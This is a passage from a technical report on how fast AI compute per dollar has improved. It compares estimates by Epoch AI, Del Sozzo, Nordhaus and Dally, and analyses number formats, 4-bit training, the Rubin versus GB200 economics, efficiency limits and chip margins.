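Estimates published before 2022 varied much more widely, from 5 to 15 years for a tenfold gain. One of the fastest, a doubling every 1.5 years, came from a dataset with errors that its compilers later corrected. Another, a doubling every 1.8 years for a type of 16-bit operation, was based on nine data points. A yearly rate looks equally precise whether it comes from nine chips or 470, so the sample size is worth checking before using the rate.

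### Why the estimates differ

The choice of number format makes the largest difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that an H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, mainly because its tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, work with the shorter format. It still measured price-performance in FP32, finding that it doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning hardware and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, but warned that FP32 is biased against specialised chips. A researcher who worked on the 2022 study later judged the Epoch AI analysis technically accurate but perhaps misleading because of its focus on FP32.

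Switching to FP16 partway through a series creates the opposite problem. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their FP32 speed for the earlier years. Their 41% therefore includes the one-off gain from moving to 16 bits. It also includes the gain from tensor cores, because they always used the fastest circuits available. Epoch AI tracked tensor cores separately, across a wider range of hardware, and found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, compared with the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Neither figure accounts for price.

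The measured rate is highest when each chip is rated in its shortest number format. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. A 2024 version compares 19 trillion FP16 operations a second on the P100 of 2016 with 20,000 trillion FP4 operations a second on the B200 of 2024, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. But a factor of four comes from using a quarter of the bits, and another factor of two from quoting the newer chip's sparse peak. Without these, the gain is 132-fold, or 84% a year. The gain per dollar is smaller still, because the newer chip costs far more.

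Counting bit-operations corrects for the shorter numbers, but if a chip is exceptionally fast in one format, its score depends on which format the researcher picks. The B300, for example, is about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two. In Epoch AI's figures, the closely related GB300 delivers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But in the training benchmarks in the previous section, the two chips had the same cost per operation in FP8, and also in FP4. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmarks used hourly ownership costs rather than purchase prices, but it suggests that some of the recent gain in peak performance hasn't yet reached training runs.

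Studies also define "top" GPUs differently. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu selected the best value for money each month, while Del Sozzo and colleagues selected the fastest GPU each year. The fastest GPUs' FP16 speed grew 69% a year and their price 23%, so speed per dollar grew about 37% a year (1.69 / 1.23). That is slightly slower than for all data-centre GPUs, because the newest flagship is rarely good value. Spending-weighted averages reflect a new chip when customers receive it in quantity, which can be a year or more after its announcement.

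Using server prices instead of chip prices changes the measured growth in speed per dollar only if the two prices change at different rates. Suppose the rest of a server costs 64% as much as its chips, the ratio that Cottier and colleagues used. A new chip doubles the speed at the same price, but needs power and cooling equipment that makes the rest of the server 30% more expensive. Speed per dollar of chip then rises by 100%, and speed per dollar of server by 79%. If the price of the rest of the server had stayed the same, both measures would have doubled.

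Another difficulty is that Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost. This is partly why the TPU v6e looked so cheap in the earlier comparison with the H100. Amazon's Trainium2 likewise offered 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar in late 2025. Using procurement prices hardly inflates the 49% figure, since fitting a line only to the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48%. The effect is small because procurement prices raise the average throughout the period, which shifts the line up without changing its slope much.

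Inflation matters less. Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust their 41% for it. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the figure would be about 44% in constant dollars, and much of the remaining gap to Epoch AI's 49% is well within the margin of error.

Some researchers report the fall in the price of a given speed instead of the rise in speed per dollar. Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found that this price fell about 24% a year across many kinds of GPU, which is equivalent to speed per dollar growing 32% a year.

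### The longer record of computing costs

The cost of computing was falling rapidly long before GPUs existed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, starting with manual calculation. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured machines by the time they took to do standard tasks, which progressed from simple addition to suites of demanding programs. His costs included the machine's price, spread over its working life, and its operating expenses. After adjusting for inflation, he found that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

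Nearly all of that fall came after about 1944. Before then, mechanical calculators had improved by only a few per cent a year. Nordhaus reports later progress as logarithmic rates (the slope b of the fitted line), not ordinary percentages. The two are close when growth is slow, but a logarithmic rate of 69% means a quantity doubles every year. The table converts his cost figures.

| Periods compared | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Yearly growth in computing per dollar |
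|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | 39% | 48% |
| 1950s to 1960s | 43% | 53% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 31% | 36% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 29% | 33% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 74% | 110% |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 61% | 83% |

Computing per dollar from AI chips has grown 30% to 49% a year, roughly as fast as in the 1960s to 1980s and far slower than in the 1990s, when it more than doubled every year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to newer types of chip and cloud computing, and found that costs had kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. These comparisons are loose, because Nordhaus measured completed tasks on general-purpose computers, while the AI estimates measure peak arithmetic.

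Estimates of how fast Intel's processors fell in price depend heavily on the method. The official American producer price index showed processor prices falling 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, put the fall at 42% a year after adjusting for quality. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year by the first estimate and 72% by the second.

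The official index used the matched-model method, which follows the price of the same product over time. This worked while Intel cut the price of old processors whenever it released better ones. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 or 2001 within a year of its release, but by the 2010s it did so for only about 20% of new models. When list prices stay flat, a matched-model index shows almost no change, even if each new processor offers far more performance for the same money. Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on performance and uses that estimate to calculate how much the price of a given level of performance has changed.

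Their result also depended on measuring performance with benchmark tasks. When they used technical characteristics such as clock speed instead, the measured fall in prices slowed sharply after 2004. Clock speeds had stopped rising because the chips ran too hot, but Intel was making processors faster in other ways. The same error could occur with AI chips. A matched-model index using Epoch AI's prices would show little besides the H100's drop from $30,000 to $26,000, and would miss the whole gain from Blackwell.

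### Choosing an estimate

For a forecast that starts from what companies now pay, the spending-weighted rate has the most relevant data but covers the shortest period. For a forecast over a decade, 30% to 41% has more history behind it. The best choice depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable estimate | Yearly growth per dollar | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more peak performance has the average dollar spent on AI chips been buying? | Epoch AI, 24 chips, 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) | Covers one major change of generation |
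| How fast does leading data-centre hardware improve, counting the server? | Epoch AI, leading chips | 30% | Ignores how many of each chip customers buy |
| How fast has 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs become cheaper? | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | Includes the one-off move to 16-bit hardware; no inflation adjustment |
| How fast do the largest AI supercomputers improve per dollar? | Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 | About 32% | Ends before Blackwell became common |
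| How fast did GPUs in general improve in a fixed format? | Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | FP32 misses most gains specific to AI |
| What rates has computing sustained over decades? | Nordhaus, 1940s–2006 | 33–110% | General-purpose computers, not AI chips |

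## Technical sources of cheaper compute and how far each can go

The yearly gains of 30% to 49% in the previous section combine several kinds of engineering progress, some of which can happen only once. For example, going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers made chips far faster, but there are only four bits left to remove. Forecasters therefore need to know what produced a trend before they extend it.

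The best-known breakdown comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compared Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2024 and found that a single chip had become about 5,000 times as fast at inference, which means running a trained model. He attributed the gain to five sources:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
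|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to FP4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in a package instead of one | 2 | 8% |

The factors multiply to 4,800, but that is the gain in speed per chip, not per dollar. The factors in the last two rows do little to lower the cost of training. A second die roughly doubles the silicon the buyer pays for. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) says programmers basically ignored sparsity because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate.

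Without those two rows, the gain is 1,200-fold, or 81% a year. Excluding number formats too reduces it to 37.5-fold, or 35% a year. Smaller transistors alone gave a threefold gain in twelve years, or less than 10% a year.

An earlier version of Dally's list, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), ended with the H100. It gave 16 for number formats, 2.5 for transistors and the same 12.5 for instructions. So instructions, the second-largest source of progress, added nothing between the H100 and Blackwell.

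### Smaller transistors

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, but the names no longer match physical dimensions. In a 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally estimated that the processes Nvidia used improved threefold between 2012 and 2024, judging by performance per watt, although the number in their names fell sevenfold, from 28 to 4. The spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. He expects diminishing returns from future processes.

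A new manufacturing process can still fit more transistors on a chip. Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometre process and has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell, with the same layout of two very large dies.

The saving from a denser chip depends on what its silicon costs. If the silicon in a Rubin costs 30% more than in a Blackwell, each transistor costs 19% less (1.3 times the cost divided by 1.6 times the transistors). That saving would apply only to the logic dies, so if they made up a fifth of a chip's production cost, the whole chip would cost about 4% less for the same number of transistors.

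Shrinking transistors also used to greatly reduce the power each one needed, which let designers run more of them at once. Rubin's 16-bit speed is about 1.6 times that of the GB200, but its power rating is up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,200. By those ratings, Rubin does fewer 16-bit operations per watt than its predecessor. The comparison is a little unfair because a chip may not draw its full rated power on 16-bit work, but it doesn't suggest that the new process saved much energy.

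### Larger packages

A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia got around this in Blackwell by joining two of the largest possible dies with a very fast link, so that software treats them as one chip. Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" in counting this as a twofold gain.

Any saving per dollar from larger packages comes from the equipment around the chip. With more computing in each package, a data centre needs fewer packages, boards and network links for the same work. In the cost breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, servers and networking made up 46% of hardware and energy costs. If a larger package cut both by a fifth per operation, the total would fall by about 9%. Manufacturers can't keep enlarging packages cheaply, because bigger ones are harder to cool and more likely to warp. Rubin already needs a two-part heat spreader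 and a stiffener.

Stacking dies is the next step. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to do this much as AMD's chips have since the MI300X. Stacking shortens the distance data travels but doesn't reduce the amount of silicon.

### Specialised matrix units

A processor uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that this overhead was about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction in an older manufacturing process. One multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers took only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy went to overhead.

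Nvidia solved this by making each instruction do more. From 2017 its tensor cores could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add the result to a third with one instruction. That instruction performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead. Total energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 in Dally's table.

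In Nvidia's current chips, the overhead has fallen to about 11%. Removing all of it would save little more than a tenth of the energy, so this source of savings is almost used up. Designers can still give more of a chip's area to matrix arithmetic. Rubin's tensor cores are twice as wide as Blackwell's for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, but no wider for 16-bit numbers. Dally warns against going much further and building the details of today's models into the chip, because researchers keep inventing new models that such a chip would run badly.

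### Why shorter numbers are so much cheaper

Number formats contributed more than any other source. Halving the bits halves the data a chip has to store and move, but it cuts the work of multiplication to about a quarter. As in long multiplication, a floating-point multiplier multiplies each significant digit of one number by each significant digit of the other. It only has to add the exponents. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, one of them implicit, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs to multiply. A common FP8 format has four, which makes 16 pairs, and FP4 has two, which makes four.

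The effect on a real chip lies between these two ratios, and also depends on how much area the designer gives each format. Blackwell does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and Rubin about 4.4 times as fast, by Chu and colleagues' ratios. Dally attributes a 32-fold gain to going from 32 bits to 4. A proportional gain would have been 8-fold, and a quadratic one 64-fold.

Four bits can represent very few values. Ignoring signs, the 4-bit numbers on Nvidia's chips are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make these usable, Nvidia's NVFP4 format divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a scale for each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.30, the scale is 0.05, so 0.30 becomes 6. Another number in the block, 0.11, becomes 2.2, which the chip rounds to 2 and later reads as 0.10. A third, 0.01, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The scale takes eight bits, so each number takes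 up 4.5 bits on average.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training is less tolerant of rounding than inference is, because it consists of a great many small corrections, and errors in them can accumulate. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the first large test. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4-bit and once in 8-bit arithmetic. It needed several precautions:

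- It kept about 16% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, in BF16. Training broke down when every linear layer used four bits.
- It mixed groups of numbers together before rounding some of them, with an operation called a random Hadamard transform, so that a single extreme value would not spoil the scale for its block.
- It scaled the parameters in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded values.
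- It rounded gradients, the corrections that training makes, at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 once, which is right on average.

The usual measure of a language model in training is its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding (56.7% against 59.5%), although Nvidia suspects the gap is due to noise in the tests.

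Nvidia has since used the method on much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) one with 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active. Nvidia trained the larger model on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To check whether the four-bit format made the model worse, Nvidia copied it at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the four-bit run. The average gap was under 0.4%. This probably understates the full effect of four-bit training, since each copy started from a model already trained in that format, and in two of the three cases the gap widened as the BF16 copy trained further. The run later became unstable, but switching to BF16 didn't fix it, which suggests that the number format wasn't the cause.

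Better methods have narrowed the gap. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined techniques from several groups and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Compared with BF16, the loss was just under 1.2% higher for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 0.8% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 method. But the dense model still broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits.

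A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with compute that making up the difference can be expensive. Suppose that a model reaches a loss of 2.0, that 1.7 of this would remain however much compute the developer used, and that the other 0.3 falls in proportion to C^−0.15. These values are close to those in the Chinchilla scaling study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). A 4-bit run that ends 1% higher, at 2.02, would then need

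(0.32 / 0.30)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.5

times the compute to catch up. In the Llama benchmarks given earlier, FP4 made training only 35% to 38% faster than FP8. On these assumptions, a developer who accepted a 1% gap would have done better to stay with FP8. With a gap of 0.4%, catching up takes about 1.2 times the compute, and FP4 comes out roughly 15% ahead.

Developers can improve on this by finishing training in a higher precision. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part closed much of the gap, and in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, it used FP8 for the last few steps of its 4-bit entries.

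The speed-up is also much smaller than the chips' peak ratings imply. Four-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 8-bit on the GB200 and three times on the GB300. Part of the loss is unavoidable if some layers stay in BF16. If 15% of the arithmetic runs in BF16, at half the speed of FP8, and the rest runs at twice the speed of FP8, the run takes 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 / 2 = 0.725 times as long as in FP8, which makes it 38% faster. The same calculation for the GB300 gives 71%, about twice the measured gain, so data movement and rounding must also slow it down. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reported better results in June 2026, with GB300s training models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s, partly thanks to NVFP4. Since a GB300 costs about 1.28 times as much to own, a run with the full speed-up would cost 20% less.

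### Whether precision has a floor

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that using fewer bits had much the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters, trained with P bits, behaved like one with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the results. They also assumed that cost is proportional to N × D × P, so that halving the bits pays for a model twice as large. From 16 bits to 8 this is a good trade, because the effective size hardly falls. At very low precision it falls steeply. The best choice came out at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget, and going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

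These numbers come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats without the block scaling that makes NVFP4 work. Assuming that cost is proportional to bits can overstate the savings from low precision, because halving the bits usually yields less than a twofold gain in practice. On a chip like Rubin, however, peak speed can more than double.

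Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that some of the damage from using fewer bits is permanent, whereas in the formula more parameters can always make up for it. Suppose the ideal value of a parameter is 0.25 but the chip must round it to a whole number. Training pushes the stored value up whenever it rounds to 0 and down whenever it rounds to 1, so the rounded value keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0. However long training lasts, the average error stays higher than if the parameter were left at 0.

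Their formula therefore adds error terms that do not shrink as the model or its data grows. As the training budget rises and other errors shrink, these terms matter more, so the best precision goes up. If 4-bit arithmetic were three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit 1.8 times as fast, 8-bit would be the better choice throughout the model from about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/700 of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

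If this is right, 4-bit training offers frontier developers little, but there are reasons for doubt. The largest model in the study had 0.91 billion parameters and trained on 35.8 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The threshold is therefore an extrapolation to some 250 times more compute than the study tested. Nemotron 3 Ultra used 130 times the threshold compute with a small measured gap, although that doesn't show that four bits were the cheapest choice. Other research is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that in models of up to 324 million parameters, the 4-bit penalty shrank as compute grew but did not disappear. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that low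 precision doesn't necessarily limit how accurate a model can become, and that the outcome depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens.

Four-bit training clearly works, but how much it saves is disputed. Going below four bits is less promising. Dally thinks chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but says the next step will be harder than the earlier ones. Rubin can store a parameter in about three bits by storing its position in a table of eight values. Its tensor cores then look up the value and multiply in FP8, so the format saves memory, mainly for inference, but not computation.

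### A worked example: Rubin against the GB200

Rubin shows how much the benefit of a new chip depends on the number format. Ibarra and colleagues put its ownership cost at $3.57 an hour and that of the GB200 at $1.84, so Rubin costs 1.94 times as much. Dividing each gain in peak performance by 1.94 gives the gain per dollar:

| What the buyer gets | Rubin relative to GB200 | The same, per dollar |
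|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 or FP8 operations | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.75 times | 1.4 times |
| Dense FP16 or BF16 operations | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |

After upgrading, a developer who trains in BF16 would pay about 21% more per operation, while one who trains in FP8 could pay 45% less. That 45% saving means about 1.8 times as many operations per dollar. If the two generations are about two years apart, this is a gain of 34% a year, within the range of the longer trends in the previous section.

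A mixture of formats gives an intermediate result. Suppose 85% of the arithmetic runs in FP8 and 15% in BF16. If an FP8 operation takes one unit of time on the GB200, the average operation takes 0.85 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15 units on that chip. On Rubin it takes 0.85 / 3.5 + 0.15 × 2 / 1.6 = 0.43 units, 44% of which goes to the BF16 operations. Rubin is then 2.7 times as fast, and the gain per dollar is about 1.4 times, down from 1.8 times with FP8 alone.

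All of this assumes that Rubin reaches the same share of its peak speed as the GB200. In the Llama benchmark, the GB200 achieved 2,129 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, or 43% of its peak. At the same utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $1.3 million on Rubin, compared with $2.4 million on the GB200. The advantage would disappear if Rubin's utilisation fell to about 24%. The early results that Ibarra and colleagues discuss are for inference, where Rubin's extra memory bandwidth helps more than it would in training. They found that Rubin's cost per token was about two-thirds of the GB200's when it served each user slowly, and about a third at high speeds.

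Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion FP4 operations a second for Rubin, but this figure relies on skipping zeros during inference. The dense figure of 35,000 trillion applies to training.

### Memory, connections and software

A faster chip also needs data faster. Epoch AI found that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Rubin's memory bandwidth rose by less than its 8-bit speed, so to stay fully busy it has to do about 800 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 625 for the GB200.

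Large matrices make this possible. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so with one byte per number the chip does about 2n/3 operations per byte. Rubin needs n to be at least about 1,200. Matrices in big models are much larger, but developers split them across chips. GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, so splitting them across eight chips leaves pieces only 1,536 wide. In the benchmark by Patel and Nishball, the software split them across four chips instead, which left pieces 3,072 wide and kept the chips busier.

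Splitting a model also requires chips to exchange results. Nvidia has doubled the speed of its NVLink connection in Rubin. Its network switches can also add up the results passing through them. Dally says this halves the traffic, because the chips no longer need to send the numbers once for adding and again for distribution.

Software determines how much of this hardware a run uses. During 2024, Nvidia's engineers raised BF16 utilisation on the H100 from 34% to 54%. They rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, to combine steps so that data made fewer trips to memory. They also reduced the number of processing units used for communication. In FP8, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, which cut the cost of training a GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000.

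Improvements in memory, connections and software can together raise utilisation to at most 100%. That would be a gain of 1.9 times from 54%, or 2.3 times from the GB200's 43% in FP8. Nobody reaches 100%, so the achievable gains are smaller. Progress on the H100 also slowed. Patel and Nishball found only slight improvement on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model between November 2024 and April 2025.

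Software gains recur because each new type of chip starts with immature software. Hopper kernels, written for the H100's generation, would not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to start again. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman to need new ones. These gains mostly recover performance lost in the switch to a new chip. A forecast that compounded a 57% software gain with every generation would soon predict speeds above the chips' peak.

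### How much more efficient silicon can get

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A GB200 at its peak FP8 speed uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 80 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, but even with a thousand erasures per operation the chip would be 80,000 times above the limit.

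Most of that difference is out of reach for CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all digital chips. Transistors need enough voltage to switch reliably, they leak current when idle, and every signal has to charge the wire it travels along. Moving data takes more energy than the arithmetic. In the older process that Dally uses for his examples, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, including 45 to move the address and data back and forth. Reading it from memory outside the chip takes roughly ten times more again.

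*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated the minimum energy for switching, wires and leakage. Its central estimate was that CMOS could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning hardware doubled about every three years. A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings, so at that pace CMOS would reach its limit in 23 years, in the mid-2040s. The estimate rests on uncertain assumptions about future circuits, but an error of a factor of two in either direction would move the date by only three years.

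This is a limit on energy, which makes up only about a tenth of the cost of hardware and power for a training run. Energy use affects price mainly because heat limits how much arithmetic a chip can do each second. Dally expects a further tenfold gain from hardware, less than the physical limit allows, through number formats, sparsity and reduced data movement. After that, he expects gains to come mostly from more efficient models.

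Two kinds of digital logic could loosen these limits. Reversible logic avoids erasing information, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply to it, and its circuits recover much of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat. But they need extra circuitry and have to switch slowly to recover the energy, so they need more silicon for the same speed. The energy savings don't justify the extra silicon while silicon costs so much more than electricity. Superconducting logic has no electrical resistance in its circuits, so sending signals takes very little energy, but the circuits have to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero, and the refrigeration uses far more power than the chip.

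Both exist only as small prototypes so far. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit superconducting processor, based on a nearly reversible design, with about 20,000 switching devices. By comparison, Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Dally said in the same 2026 lecture that computing without silicon is not yet competitive.

### More researchers for each gain, and AI that helps them

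Progress also takes more researchers than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling time had stayed about the same only because the industry kept hiring. Bloom and colleagues estimated that output per researcher fell by about 7% a year. If that continued and the number of researchers stopped growing, the rate of progress would halve in about ten years.

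Their study covers transistor density, so it provides little evidence about the gains from number formats and matrix units, which a much smaller group of people produced. Those gains are running out for a different reason: number formats have few bits left to cut, and there is little overhead left for matrix units to remove.

AI systems may now supply some of the extra research effort. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had achieved a 23% speedup in an important kernel used to train its Gemini models. The kernel was only a small part of the work, so total training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU. Research on number formats benefits too. In 2026 Kim and colleagues used language models and coding agents for their plotting and optimisation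 code, and for help with mathematical derivations and proofs.

Making chip design cheaper would do little for prices by itself. Dally says designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. At $330,000 per person-year, the figure Cottier and colleagues used for AI developers, that is about $1 billion. Buyers spent roughly $47 billion on Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. AI could matter much more by helping engineers produce better designs, or new designs more often. Dally expects AI agents to take over entry-level programming before hardware design, but he heads a chip-design laboratory, so he is not a neutral judge.

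AI should help most where tests are quick and cheap. Timing a kernel takes minutes. Comparing methods for 4-bit training takes longer. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Even so, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $12,000 at the GB200 rate calculated earlier, so hundreds of attempts in an automated search would be affordable. A new manufacturing process, however, needs physical experiments and, eventually, a new factory. AI could therefore bring forward the remaining gains from software and number formats by several years without making them much larger. Progress would then depend more on manufacturing, where gains have been slowest.

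## Why prices paid for compute can rise while chips improve

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent on an H100 rose by almost 40%, even though the chip was over three years old and newer ones did the same work for less. Better engineering lowers the cost of producing an operation, but the price a developer pays also includes the profits of the companies that sell chips, memory and rented machines. When hardware is scarce, those profits can rise faster than the production cost falls.

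### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts memory at $2,900 and advanced packaging at $1,100. The rest can be approximated from Epoch AI's inputs. A wafer costs $17,000 and fits about 65 B200-sized dies. If 60% of them work, each working die costs about $435, and a B200 needs two.

| Part of the B200 | Approximate cost |
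|---|---|
| 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory, at $15 per GB | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packages fail (assuming 80% succeed) | $940 |
| Two logic dies | $870 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $600 |

The selling price is far higher. gentic.news' *Nvidia B200 Costs $6,400 to Produce, Gross Margin Hits 82%* (2026) gives a range of $30,000 to $40,000. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so

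price = production cost / (1 − gross margin),

and Nvidia's margin on the chip is between 79% and 84%. For the H100, SemiAnalysis put it above 85%.

With margins this high, manufacturing improvements have little direct effect on the price. Halving the cost of the logic dies would cut the production cost by 7%, which would lower the price of a $35,000 chip by about 1% if Nvidia passed on the whole saving. If Nvidia's margin fell from 82% to 60%, the same chip would sell for $16,000 without any technical progress.

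These margins overstate Nvidia's profit. They leave out the cost of research and software, and Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from boards and trays that Nvidia probably sells at lower margins.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design themselves

Google and Amazon pay a manufacturing partner's margin, not Nvidia's, on the chips they design. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the difference in margins may account for nearly all of that advantage. At a price of $30,000 and a margin of 85%, an H100 costs Nvidia $4,500 to make. If Nvidia sold H100s at cost, they would provide 5.8 times as much performance per dollar as they do at the 2025 price of $26,000. By this rough calculation, Google's chip isn't much cheaper to make, relative to its speed, than Nvidia's.

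Google still has to pay for chip design. If designing a chip costs $1 billion, as estimated earlier for a GPU, that adds $1,000 to each chip over a production run of a million, but $10,000 over a run of 100,000. So only very large buyers can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Smaller developers who rent TPUs pay whatever margin Google adds, which Epoch AI's figures exclude. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which could push down Nvidia's prices.

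### The memory shortage

Epoch AI calculated spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips by multiplying each chip's component costs by the number produced each quarter. Between early 2024 and late 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the total, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Annual spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

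It is fairly certain that memory's share of the cost rose. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the plausible ranges are 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. The ranges overlap only if the estimates for all the components were wrong in the least favourable directions at once. But newer chips carry more memory (the B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100), so its share could rise without memory becoming more expensive per gigabyte.

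Memory prices rose sharply in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers, so AI chips compete with servers, PCs and phones for the same factories. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% larger, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

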